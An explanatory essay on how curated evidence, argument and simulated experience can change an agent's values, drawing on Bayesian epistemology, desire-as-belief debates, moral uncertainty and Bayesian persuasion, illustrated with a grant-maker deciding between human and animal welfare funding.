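# How an agent's values can be shaped by selected observations, argument and simulated experience

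## What values are and what it means for them to change

An agent is anything that forms beliefs, evaluates outcomes and chooses actions, which includes people and can include AI systems. An agent's values are the things it cares about for their own sake, such as friendship, honesty or an end to cruelty. Its considered judgements and choices show what these are. Values can change over a lifetime. Two cousins, one raised among hunters and the other among vegetarians, may come to care about quite different things even though they are equally intelligent and well informed.

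Much of this change comes from what the agent observes, the arguments it hears, and what it lives through or imagines. Often someone or something has selected this input beforehand. Teachers pick the set books, editors pick the footage, and a recommendation algorithm picks the next video. A *curator* is whoever or whatever makes the selection. An agent has *immunity* if the curator's choices make no difference to the values the agent ends up with. One might expect a perfectly rational agent to have immunity, since it should allow for the selection. Whether this is right depends on how beliefs and values each respond to selected input, and beliefs are the easier place to start.

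### Credence and utility

An agent's *credence* in a claim is its degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1, so somebody who is 80 per cent confident of rain has credence 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that most Bayesians accept two rules about credences. The first is that an agent's credences must add up to 1 across a set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. The second is that an agent who learns some evidence E should *conditionalise*, which means that its new credence in a hypothesis H should equal its old credence in H given E. To do this, the agent drops its credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

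For example, a grant-maker at a foundation might have credence 0.4 that a job-training charity works. The results of a trial are due soon. She thinks the chance of a good result is 0.8 if the charity works and 0.2 if it doesn't. She spreads her credence over four possibilities, because the charity may or may not work and the result may be good or bad in either case.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after a good result |
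|---|---|---|
| Charity works, good result | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Charity works, poor result | 0.08 | 0 |
| Charity fails, good result | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Charity fails, poor result | 0.48 | 0 |

The result is good, which leaves two possibilities with a total credence of 0.44. She divides each credence by 0.44, so her credence that the charity works rises from 0.4 to about 0.73. Conditionalisation always preserves the ratio between surviving possibilities, here 8 to 3, but it doesn't determine what her starting credences should have been. If two people with different starting credences see the same hundred black ravens and both conditionalise correctly, one can become more confident that the next raven will be black while the other becomes less confident. "Subjective" Bayesians permit any internally coherent starting credences.

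To act, an agent needs preferences as well as beliefs. Decision theorists represent preferences with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses holidays as an example. Suppose you like Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Bangkok's utility then depends on when you would be indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery ticket that wins Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. If you are indifferent when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. This sum, which weights each prize's utility by its probability, is the lottery's *expected utility*. On the orthodox theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest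 expected utility. The numbers are meaningful only relative to each other. If we gave Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get 4, and these numbers would represent the same preferences.

A utility function represents what an agent prefers, but not why. You might rank Cardiff first because you love the place, or because a rich aunt lives there. Philosophers mark this difference by separating what an agent wants as a means from what it wants for its own sake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, you want an espresso, believe the best one is at the bar on Main Street, and so come to want to go to Main Street. That desire is *instrumental*, and it would vanish if the belief did. Desires that do not arise in this way are *ultimate*, and there must be some, or the chain of wanting one thing for the sake of another would run in a circle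 or never end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) makes a parallel point about goodness. If you keep asking why it is good to help people in need, you eventually reach something you can only say is good because "it just is". The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed finding such stopping points by imagining a thing existing entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would still be good. A person can test their own desires in a similar way by asking whether they would still want something if it led to nothing further.

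*Value change* is a change in what an agent cares about for its own sake. If you go to Main Street only for coffee and lose interest in it when the coffee bar closes, you have changed your belief about where to get coffee, not your values.

### Three influences

*Selected observations* are true observations that a curator has chosen from a larger set. For example, a documentary maker might film two hundred hours of footage at forty farms and broadcast fifty minutes of it. All the footage is real, but it may lead some viewers to give up pork for good even though a fair sample would not have moved them.

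An *argument* is a chain of reasoning, and it may contain no new fact about the world. Suppose a friend gets you to agree that kicking a dog for fun is wrong, then asks what difference between a dog and a pig makes it all right to keep the pig in a crate. You already knew about dogs and pigs, but you had never compared the two judgements.

*Simulated experience* is experience that comes from imagination, fiction, virtual reality or an artificial environment instead of from the event itself. For example, a novel can give a healthy twenty-year-old some idea of what it is like to lose one's memory at eighty.

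Ordinary persuasion mixes all of these. The documentary probably has a narrator who argues, and a shot from a sow's eye level meant to make the viewer imagine being the sow. But each works through its own mechanism, so an agent with a good defence against one may have none against another. For example, someone who corrects carefully for biased footage may still be unable to resist a clever argument.

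A threat can make people act against their values without changing those values. Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, an essay on whether human values are fixed, therefore counts behaviour at gunpoint as "pretend" change. Drugs, brain surgery and an engineer's edits to an AI system's parameters can really change values, but they do so without giving the agent anything to observe, consider or imagine. The distinction is not completely sharp, since a tired or drugged listener also hears arguments. Which ways of changing a person's values are acceptable is a separate question, and Ammann's answer depends on how far the person steers the process.

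### The case for malleable values

Ammann distinguishes three kinds of value change. In *replacement*, a new value replaces an old one on the same issue, as when Anna changes her view of the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. In *development*, an agent gains a new value and keeps its existing ones, as when Bob, who has always valued courage, comes to value compassion as well. In *refinement*, an existing value becomes more detailed. For example, Clara once took honesty to mean never knowingly saying something false, and now thinks it also forbids misleading people with true statements. Ammann does not insist that these kinds exclude one another or cover every case.

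Ammann uses two criteria to judge whether a value change is genuine. The change must be substantial, meaning it alters the person's values as a whole in some non-trivial way and shows up in how they reason and behave. It must also have had other possible outcomes. Clara, for example, might have refined her idea of honesty in another direction and come to care about whether people are honest from duty or from inclination, or about when a white lie is acceptable. If only one outcome had been possible, Ammann would say that a value Clara already held had simply unfolded.

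The test depends mostly on the requirement of an alternative path, which is vague. Ammann admits that the phrase "in the relevant sense", which qualifies the requirement throughout, leaves a good deal unexplained. If every human being came to love their child on first holding it, nobody's path could have been different, so by this test nobody's values would have changed. That seems odd for a mother who had cared nothing for babies the week before. The requirement is still the right one for thinking about curators, because a curator can make a difference only where more than one outcome is possible.

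Some of Ammann's evidence comes from everyday observation. A child who wants to be a vet may grow up wanting to be a violinist, and people who had no views on marriage or pacifism at seven have them as adults. Adults are also often unsure what they value. Fin, a character in the essay, does not know what to think about the moral status of animals, and may decide by extending an old value or forming a new one. Ammann also draws on philosophers' accounts of experiences that transform a person, and of people who set out to acquire a value they do not yet have.

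Ammann's preferred argument is more abstract. People have limited minds and are not born knowing every situation the world might contain, so they sometimes meet one they have never considered and have no attitude towards. They need an attitude to act sensibly, and Ammann argues that forming one towards something genuinely new is a value change. New technology creates many such situations. Reliable contraception raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women that earlier generations had not faced in that form, and artificial wombs would raise new questions about parenthood.

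The starting point is hard to dispute, and it fits awkwardly with the Bayesian picture, because conditionalisation only redistributes credence among possibilities the agent has already thought of. The last step, from a new attitude to a new value, is weaker. A person who cares only about suffering can learn of artificial wombs for the first time, work out how much suffering they would cause or prevent, and reach a firm view without acquiring any new ultimate value. The step therefore needs the further premise that people's existing values are too sketchy to determine the answer. That is surely true of most people. Clara's first idea of honesty, for example, did not settle what to say about misleading truths. But the premise is about what human values are like, and it does not follow from the limits of human minds alone.

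### Were the values there all along?

One could resist Ammann's conclusion by saying that the adult's values were latent in the child. On this view, the child was always going to be a pacifist, and growing up only brought this out.

Ammann replies with the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious. That revulsion could grow into pacifism, or equally into the view that the state must keep a firm monopoly of force because anything else leads to more bloodshed. An observer cannot tell which values the child will have, for one of two reasons. The outcome may be settled without the observer knowing it, in which case Ammann says the latent value is an unobservable extra that doesn't help anyone predict anything. Or the outcome may be open and depend on what the child encounters, in which case values are malleable. Inborn tendencies are compatible with this as long as they only make some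 outcomes more likely.

This reply suggests that latent values explain nothing, but it doesn't refute them. The latent-value theory would become useful if psychologists could measure something in five-year-olds that predicted their politics at forty, whatever their schooling, friends and reading. A reader commented under Ammann's essay that polling people at various ages would settle whether values change. Polls could show that people's stated values change, but not whether their underlying values had changed or latent ones had emerged. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare similar children who had different experiences and see whether they ended up with different values.

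### Are the deepest values fixed?

The more serious objection is that people can come to care about new things while their deeper values stay the same. In Ammann's example, I like chocolates, and I value having the yellow box because I think there are some in it. When I find it empty I lose interest, but nobody would say that my values had changed in any way that matters. Similarly, Garry, who worked at poetry until he loved it, may have wanted pleasure all along and found a good new source of it.

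Economists have defended this view. Dietrich and List (2011) point out that in standard models of rational choice, an agent's fundamental preferences stay fixed while its information improves. Stigler and Becker (1977) went furthest, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody, and tried to explain apparent changes in taste without assuming that tastes change.

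Their main example is music. The more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want, and the economist Alfred Marshall attributed this to a change in the listener. Stigler and Becker instead give the listener an unchanging utility function U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation enjoyed and Z is everything else. Listeners produce appreciation themselves, from the time t they spend listening and a stock S of skill and training, which past listening builds up. As S grows, each hour yields more appreciation. Suppose a novice needs an hour to produce one unit and an experienced listener needs twenty minutes. The experienced listener spends a third of the time on each unit, and so consumes more of it for the same reason that people buy more strawberries when the price falls.

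Heroin, by contrast, depletes the stock. Each dose lowers the user's capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin and costs more. A user whose demand for euphoria barely responds to its price will take more and more of the drug while enjoying it less. Stigler and Becker therefore predict that a tax should reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods much less than the use of beneficially addictive ones.

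Ammann's reply depends on what "fundamental" means. If fundamental values are simply those least likely to change, such as the wish not to go hungry, the objection fails because other values can still change. If they are values that never change, Ammann objects on two grounds. First, a theorist can always explain away a change by inventing a deeper constant (the box is wanted for the chocolate, the chocolate for tasty food, and tasty food for pleasure), and a method that can accommodate any observation doesn't explain anything. Second, the constants become so abstract that they lose their content. Knowing that Garry seeks "pleasure" does not help predict whether he will come to like jazz. Ammann adds that talking this way is also bad for us. Garry's friend Harriet, who loves poetry, would persuade few people to take it up by describing it as an effective strategy for obtaining pleasure.

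The complaint about inventing constants is a good one against "pleasure" used as a catch-all. It works less well against Stigler and Becker, who name a mechanism and derive from it a claim about taxes that the figures could contradict. The remark about Harriet is probably true, but it concerns the drawbacks of holding a theory, not whether the theory is correct. Still, Stigler and Becker say outright that their thesis that tastes are fixed cannot be proved directly, and that economists should choose between the two views by asking which is more useful.

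Even if Stigler and Becker are entirely right, a curator can still shape what a person cares about. Whoever chooses the music a child hears also influences which musical skills the child builds up. If Garry had a friend who loved jazz in place of Harriet, he might spend his evenings and money differently and form different loyalties, while his underlying desire for pleasure stayed the same. Garry's friends would say that he cares about different things. An economist could call this a change in prices, but the friends' description better captures what the curator did.

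### What evidence could decide

One way to test whether somebody wants a thing for its own sake is to see whether they still want it once it no longer serves another goal. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article from a psychology magazine, gives the example of a student who seems keen on a subject but may only be after a grade. Asking the student won't settle the question, because people often don't know their ultimate goals or won't admit to them. Before grades are given, the student's behaviour doesn't settle it either, since the same behaviour serves both goals. If the interest continues after the grades are in, the grade was not the ultimate goal.

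The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues spent decades applying this logic to kindness. In a 1981 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks, and were then offered the chance to take her place. Some had read a questionnaire that made Elaine seem very similar to them, which raises empathy, and others had read one that made her seem very different. Some could leave if they refused to take her place, while the rest would have to watch eight more trials. The students with high empathy tended to help even when they could leave, which is not what we would expect if people help only to end their own discomfort.

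A sceptic can reply that the helpers expected the memory of Elaine to trouble them. Other researchers tested this in 2009 and found that empathy was associated with helping even among people who thought they would easily put the matter out of mind. The sceptic can then suggest that the helpers feared punishment from God, who would know about even a private refusal, and the experiments did not rule that out. Researchers can test each hidden motive a sceptic proposes, but the sceptic can always propose another.

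We can repeat such a test later in a person's life. Suppose that at nineteen Garry drops poetry the day his seminar ends, but at thirty he keeps reading it through a winter in which it gives him no pleasure and impresses nobody. That would be fair evidence that poetry had changed from a means into an end for him. It would count against two rival explanations, that he reads for grades or that he reads for pleasure. It could not count against the claim that he has some unspecified underlying value that never changed, because that claim makes no prediction.

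Observing more of an agent's behaviour is not enough to work out what it values when nobody knows how rational it is. Any pattern of behaviour combines a set of goals with a way of pursuing them, and many different pairs yield the same pattern. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may want money and misjudge the odds, or he may judge the odds correctly and enjoy the hope of winning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observation singles out the right pair. Preferring simple explanations doesn't single it out either, and some of the pairs that remain would serve the agent very badly if anyone acted on them. The observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone also can't show whether an agent's values have changed. If the man stops buying tickets, he may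 no longer enjoy the hope of winning, or he may have corrected his estimate of the odds.

### The grant-maker's question

The grant-maker's decision about animal welfare is harder than the one about job training. She has credence 0.3 that animal suffering matters as much as equal human suffering, and she will fund animal welfare once that credence reaches 0.5. She could derive this threshold from expected utility. Suppose a given sum relieves twice as much suffering among animals as among people, and animal suffering matters either as much as equal human suffering or not at all. If p is her credence that it matters as much, the animal grant has an expected value of 2p and the human grant has a value of 1, so the two are equal at p = 0.5. At her current credence of 0.3, the animal grant is worth only 0.6, so she funds the human grant.

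A curator who wants a donor to give her money to animals could show her footage from the worst farms, argue with her, or use a virtual reality headset to simulate being kept in a crate. We can ask how much each method changes her credence that animals should get the money, and whether a different curator would have moved it the other way.

The example treats a value as a belief about what matters, which can be true or false and held with more or less confidence. This makes the arithmetic possible, but it is a substantial assumption, and many philosophers deny that caring about something is a kind of belief. It also reopens the dispute about fixed foundations. Anyone who thinks the grant-maker's one ultimate value is to relieve whatever suffering matters will say that a move from 0.3 to 0.5 is only learning, like finding out what is in the yellow box.

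## When values respond to evidence

If the grant-maker's move from 0.3 to 0.5 is only learning, then evidence can change what she funds without changing what she cares about for its own sake. A formula from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) shows how.

### Wanting something more without valuing anything differently

In Jeffrey's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people believe and desire the same kind of thing, namely propositions. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, and a possible world is a complete way things could be. "It rains at noon" is the set of all the worlds where it rains at noon. An agent's own acts are propositions too, so the grant-maker can both have a credence in "the foundation funds the job-training charity" and want it to be true. The desirability of a proposition A is

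V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × V(w),

where the sum runs over all worlds w, P(w | A) is the agent's credence in w given A, and V(w) is the value of w to the agent. In other words, V(A) is the average value of the ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each of them is if A is true.

Let A be the proposition that the foundation funds the job-training charity. To keep the sum short, we can group worlds that are alike in the respects she cares about. Suppose she assigns a value of 10 to worlds where she funds the charity and it works, −2 to worlds where she funds it and it fails, and 0 to worlds where she keeps the money. Suppose also that deciding to fund the charity doesn't change how likely she thinks it is to work.

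| How A could come true | Value | Credence given A, before the trial | Credence given A, after a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity works | 10 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| The charity fails | −2 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| **V(A)** | | **2.8** | **6.7** |

After a good result, her desire to fund the charity more than doubles. A poor result would have cut her credence that it works to about 0.14 and V(A) to about −0.3, and she would have kept the money. Either result leaves the column of values unchanged, because the trial is evidence about whether people find work through the charity, not about how much their finding work is worth to her. In this model, learning can change how much an agent wants almost anything she is unsure about, including her own acts, but it never changes the value of a fully described world, so if these are her basic values, evidence cannot change them.

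David Hume held a similar view in the eighteenth century, writing that "reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". Lewis, in *Desire as Belief II* (1996, reprinted in 1999), took Hume to mean that belief is the slave of desire, so people act to serve their values, guided by their credences.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Many people would describe their own changes of heart differently. A woman who gives up pork after reading about pigs may say that she came to believe it was wrong to eat them, and that she stopped wanting to because of that belief. On the simplest version of this opposite picture, a rational agent desires A exactly as much as she believes that A would be good:

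V(A) = P(A is good).

The *desire-as-belief thesis*, as David Lewis called it, says that an agent desires something to the degree that they believe it would be good. Credences lie between 0 and 1, so the thesis requires desirabilities to be put on the same scale. Lewis argued that no agent who conditionalises on new evidence can keep to it.

A numerical example illustrates his simplest argument. Let A now be the proposition that the government bans sow crates this year, and G the proposition that the ban would be good. The grant-maker has credence 0.5 in A and 0.3 in G, and at first she regards them as unrelated. By the thesis, she desires the ban to degree 0.3.

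Now suppose she learns that the ban has passed. Lewis assumes that V(A) stays the same, an assumption known as *invariance*. This seems reasonable because Jeffrey's formula already averages only over worlds where A is true, so ruling out the others doesn't affect the average. But the thesis must still hold after she hears the news, so her credence in G must also stay at 0.3. P(G | A) must therefore equal P(G), which means that her credence that the ban would be good must be independent of whether it passes.

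She meets that condition at the start, but she can easily stop meeting it. Suppose a colleague she trusts completely on both politics and ethics tells her that at least one of A and G is true but won't say which.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| Ban passes and would be good | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Ban passes and would not be good | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Ban fails and would be good | 0.15 | 0.23 |
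| Ban fails and would not be good | 0.35 | 0 |

Her credence in G has risen to 0.46. Her credence in G given A is still 0.3, because the colleague's remark ruled out none of the worlds where the ban passes. By the thesis, she now desires the ban to degree 0.46. If she then hears that it has passed, her credence in G falls to 0.3, so by the thesis her desire should fall too, but by invariance it should stay at 0.46. This conflict arises except in trivial cases, where she was already certain about A, about G, or that at least one of them was true. Lewis rejected the thesis because he would not give up conditionalisation.

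Lewis's original argument, in *Desire as Belief* (1988), used evidence that shifts an agent's credences without making her certain of anything. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain that under such a shift the credence in "A is good" changes by a linear rule, while the desirability of A changes by a ratio of two linear rules, so the two no longer match. They add that weakening the thesis so that desire need only be close or proportional to belief doesn't help, because desire can end up much stronger or much weaker than belief.

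Lewis aimed the argument at people who think that beliefs about the good can produce desires, and he suspected that they were really hoping for an objective ethics. But the algebra doesn't depend on what G means. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that we could replace "A is good" with "A would satisfy my considered desires" and the contradiction would still follow. If Lewis is right, the argument is as much a problem for a subjectivist who is unsure what would satisfy her considered desires as for someone who believes in moral facts.

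### Ways out, and what they cost

In Lewis's proof, "the ban would be good" expresses the same proposition before and after the colleague speaks. Hájek and Pettit deny that it has to. On some theories of ethics, "good" is *indexical*, like "I" or "here", so what it expresses depends on the speaker and their state of mind. G. E. Moore described one such theory, on which a person who calls the ban good is saying that they approve of it. On that theory, when the grant-maker's attitudes change, her sentence expresses a new proposition, and her credence in that proposition can match her new degree of desire.

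Lewis anticipated this and thought it too easy. For almost any degree of desire, there is some proposition in which the agent has exactly that much credence. If we may pick a new proposition each time, we have no reason to think we have picked the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit don't mind that the solution is easy, but they do worry about disagreement. If I call the ban good and you deny it, each of us has only reported an attitude, and we haven't contradicted each other. They answer that people who assume they have similar minds will take a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has made a mistake, and so will still have something to discuss. That seems fair for two friends arguing, but it helps less with a curator. If a film changes what a viewer approves of, then on the indexical reading it also changes which question she is asking when she asks whether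 eating pork is good, and it is hard to call the film evidence on either question.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "good" fixed. They describe each world as a pair of a factual state (all the physical facts) and an evaluative state (all the facts about what is good). If the agent's credence in each pair is her credence in the factual state multiplied by her credence in the evaluative one, then learning a purely factual proposition doesn't change her credence in any purely evaluative one. The desire-as-belief thesis and invariance then both hold for factual propositions whose goodness is a purely evaluative matter, and they continue to hold as she learns more facts. The colleague's remark doesn't affect this result because it mixes fact and value, and Bradley and List allow only factual evidence.

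If the agent sees a connection between A and its goodness, there seems to be no reason to insist that learning A leaves her desire for A unchanged. For example, if she trusts the legislature a little, the passing of a ban is some evidence that the ban is good, and it would be odd if the news made no difference to how much she favoured it. Three claims therefore cannot all be true: that desire matches belief about the good, that learning A never changes the desire for A, and that A is sometimes correlated with its own goodness. Followers of Hume drop the first. Anyone who keeps it must drop one of the others, and the choice matters a great deal for curators, because if A is never correlated with its own goodness, no quantity of facts will change what an agent believes to be good.

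Bradley and Stefánsson think invariance should go anyway, because it conflicts with the usual reading of Jeffrey's own theory. On that reading V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, and a proposition that is certain to be true is no news, so its desirability is fixed at zero. If you are almost sure you will survive the day, you won't be excited to hear that you will, and once you are certain of it the news is worth nothing. (Jeffrey's commitments are not quite so clear, since Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, notes that Jeffrey also accepted a thesis that implies invariance.)

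If V measures news, the charity example needs a small correction. The numbers assigned to worlds do change when the grant-maker learns something, but they all change by the same amount, just as the heights of surrounding peaks do when a climber measures them from higher up. The order of the worlds and the gaps between them stay the same, so the trial still did not alter her basic values.

Lewis defended invariance by arguing that a full description of a world includes what is good in it, so we value the world by following that description. He imagined a world where pain is the only good and everyone is about to be in agony for ever, and said that he had to value it highly, although he gave it almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this requires descriptions of worlds to include how good those worlds are. Someone can accept that there is a fact about whether rain tomorrow would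 be good without accepting such strange descriptions.

Even without invariance, the simple thesis fails for a more homely reason. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann. It would be about twice as desirable to save both, but you can't be twice as confident of anything as you already are that saving Ann would be good. Goodness therefore has to come in degrees, and Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a thesis that allows for them. A rational agent desires A to the extent of its *expected* goodness:

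V(A) = Σ g × P(the world is good to degree g | A).

This is Jeffrey's formula with the worlds sorted by how good they are. Broome thinks both sides can accept it, because they disagree only about whether a world's goodness ultimately comes from people's desires. Bradley and Stefánsson find that the formula stays consistent as the agent learns only if the set of worlds at each level of goodness is allowed to change. This is close to Hájek and Pettit's indexical proposal.

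### Acting on divided moral beliefs

Much recent work on practical decisions assumes that people can have credences in moral claims, as they do in claims about the weather, without trying to settle the metaphysics of morality. An agent with *moral uncertainty* has credences in rival moral views and must act without being sure which is right.

She could follow the view she finds most likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* objects that this seems reckless if she has credence 0.49 that some species of animal matters morally and an act would do its members enormous harm for a tiny human benefit. Following the most likely view also makes her choice depend on how finely she divides up the views. If she splits her credence among thousands of slightly different theories, the most likely one may have less than 1 per cent of it.

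The main alternative is to weight each view by her credence in it. If c₁(A), c₂(A) and so on are the values of an act A according to views T₁, T₂ and so on, she should choose the act with the highest

EC(A) = Σ cᵢ(A) × P(Tᵢ).

An agent that *maximises expected choiceworthiness* weights an option's value on each moral view by its credence in that view, then chooses the option with the highest total. Makins illustrates this in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* with a lottery winner who is unsure between two views. The winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial view, on which giving to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving to relatives is worth 10, and credence 0.6 in a family-centred view, on which the same gifts are worth 40 and 60. Giving to the charity scores 424 (0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40) and giving to relatives scores 40 (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60). The charity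 scores higher even though the winner thinks the family-centred view is more likely, because the two gifts differ in value far more on the impartial view.

The grant-maker's threshold of 0.5 for animal welfare came from the same rule. The animal grant was worth 2 if animal suffering matters as much as human suffering and 0 if it doesn't matter, while the human grant was worth 1 either way.

That threshold rests on an unstated assumption that relieving a person's suffering is worth the same amount on both views. A moral view may rank the options, and even fix the ratios between the gaps, without fixing a unit of value. We could multiply all the first view's numbers by three, making the animal grant worth 6 and the human grant 3, and the same choices would follow from it in every case. But the combined scores would then be 1.8 for animals and 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 for people, so she should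 fund animal welfare now. Her threshold has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, although she has learned nothing and neither view has changed.

This is the problem of comparing stakes across moral views, and MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule only for views whose stakes we can measure and compare. For other views, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, borrow methods from the theory of voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several attempts to make the comparison:

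- The *common ground* approach looks for something both views value equally and uses it as the unit. The grant-maker's two views agree about people, which is what justified the original numbers. It is much harder to find a shared unit for a utilitarian, who adds up welfare, and a Kantian, who thinks in terms of duties.
- The *universal scale* approach holds that all moral views place acts on a single scale of choiceworthiness. It would solve the problem, but it is far from obvious that there is such a scale.
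- Ted Lockhart proposed giving each view an equal range between the best and worst options in the choice at hand.

When two grants are on offer, Lockhart's proposal leaves the threshold at 0.5, because the range is 1 on both views. Adding the option of leaving the money in the bank, worth 0 on either view, raises the range on the first view to 2. We must then halve that view's numbers, and the threshold rises to two-thirds. She would never choose to leave the money in the bank, but a curator who drew up the list of options could change her decision by adding it.

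A curator can also exploit stakes. A third view might hold that animal suffering matters a hundred times as much as human suffering, making the animal grant worth 200 on the common-ground scale. If someone persuades her to give this view a credence of just 0.01, it adds 2 to the animal grant's score, and the human grant cannot match it. Makins calls this *swamping*.

Makins would have a person ask how much she would desire each option if a given moral view were true, instead of how much the option is worth according to that view. Her desires then supply the common scale, and she may balance morality against self-interest. This avoids having to compare value across moral views and keeps one view from swamping the others, but it makes her choices depend heavily on her desires again, and evidence about which moral view is true need not change those. Other philosophers reject the weighting rule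 altogether. Some hold that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth, whatever she believes about it. Van de Poel, in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, rejects the rule for decisions about which risks are acceptable, partly because moral theories cannot be compared in the way it requires. These objections concern the rule as a guide to what people should do. For the rule to describe how evidence could affect someone's values, she only needs to have moral credences and act on them.

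### What a curator needs from the agent

A film about pigs might move the grant-maker from 0.3 to 0.5 by convincing her that pigs dread pain before it comes. Suppose she starts out thinking this as likely as not. Her credence that pigs' suffering matters as much as ours is 0.5 assuming they feel dread and 0.1 assuming they don't, so her overall credence is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. Footage that convinces her that pigs feel dread raises her credence to the threshold of 0.5, and footage that convinces her of the opposite lowers it to 0.1. A curator who can change her credence about dread by selecting what she sees can therefore change her moral credence too.

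She already held the conditional credences of 0.5 and 0.1 before she saw the film, and conditionalising on the fact that pigs feel dread leaves her credence in the moral claim, given that fact, at 0.5. Suppose a colleague on the same committee also starts at 0.3 but thinks dread is irrelevant to the moral claim, so his credence is 0.3 whether or not pigs feel it. Facts and values are then independent in his credences, as in the case Bradley and List describe. He could learn everything about dread in pigs and his moral credence would still be 0.3.

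A curator can use evidence to change an agent's values only if the agent treats some facts or arguments as relevant to what matters. Humeans make a similar claim about desires. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu holds that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is already among its premises. To change the colleague's values, a curator would have to find another fact that he considers relevant, find an argument that links dread to something he already accepts, or change them without relying on evidence, as a vivid experience might.

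## How selected true observations move a rational agent

Footage about dread can change how much the grant-maker thinks pigs' suffering matters, because she treats dread as relevant to that question. A curator who wants her to fund animal welfare can't choose footage that always raises her estimate if she conditionalises, knows how the curator chooses and is shown only true things. The curator can still influence her quite a lot, and economists and statisticians have worked out how much.

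### Why evidence cannot raise credence on average

In the job-training example, the two possible results would have raised the grant-maker's credence to about 0.73 or lowered it to about 0.14. The average of these, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14 = 0.4, which is her starting credence.

The same is true of any inquiry. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be its possible results, exactly one of which she will learn. Then

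Σ P(eᵢ) × P(H | eᵢ) = Σ P(H and eᵢ) = P(H).

Statisticians call her credence before the evidence her *prior* and her credence afterwards her *posterior*, so the rule is that her expected posterior equals her prior. If she expected a film to leave her more confident on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident before watching it.

Any chance that the agent's credence rises therefore comes with some chance that it falls. But the agent funds animal welfare once her credence reaches 0.5, so a curator who wants a grant tries to get her to that threshold as often as possible and does not care about her average credence.

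### Persuading someone who knows the design

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works through this problem with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. The same numbers apply to the grant-maker. To give the curator plenty of room to influence her, suppose the grant-maker's moral view now depends entirely on whether pigs dread pain before it comes. She is sure that animal suffering matters as much as equal human suffering if they do, and not at all if they don't. Her credence that they do is 0.3.

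The curator may commission any study of whether pigs dread pain, but must publish the full result. With no study, the grant-maker's probability that they do stays at 0.3, and she never funds animal welfare. A perfect study would settle the question, and she would fund animal welfare with probability 0.3. The curator does better with a flawed test, such as one that measures a stress hormone. The hormone always rises in pigs that dread pain, but it also has a 3/7 chance of rising if they don't. We can picture 100 situations that look just like this one to the grant-maker.

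| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs dread pain | 30 | 0 |
| Pigs do not dread pain | 30 | 40 |

A positive result comes up in 60 of the 100, and pigs dread pain in half of those. Her credence after a positive result is therefore 0.5, and she funds animal welfare. The curator has doubled the chance of a grant, from 0.3 to 0.6, without hiding or misreporting anything. She knows how the test works and why the curator chose it, but this doesn't protect her, because 0.5 is the correct credence given that knowledge and a positive result. In the courtroom version, the judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent, yet convicts 60 per cent of all defendants.

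The design works because it wastes nothing. If a positive result took her to 0.8, the curator would be using up evidence on confidence that makes no difference to the grant. If a negative result left her at 0.2, the curator would be losing some cases in which pigs do dread pain and she might have funded. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the expected-posterior rule is the only limit on such designs, in that any spread of posteriors that averages out to the prior is available from some study. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model has her do what the curator prefers. A curator who would rather not rely on this can aim for 0.51 and still succeed about 59 per cent of the time.)

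The human grant is worth 1 to her. After a positive result, the animal grant is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1, so she is no better off on average than if nobody had done any research, and the curator gets all the benefit of the study. A perfect study would have given her an average of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3.

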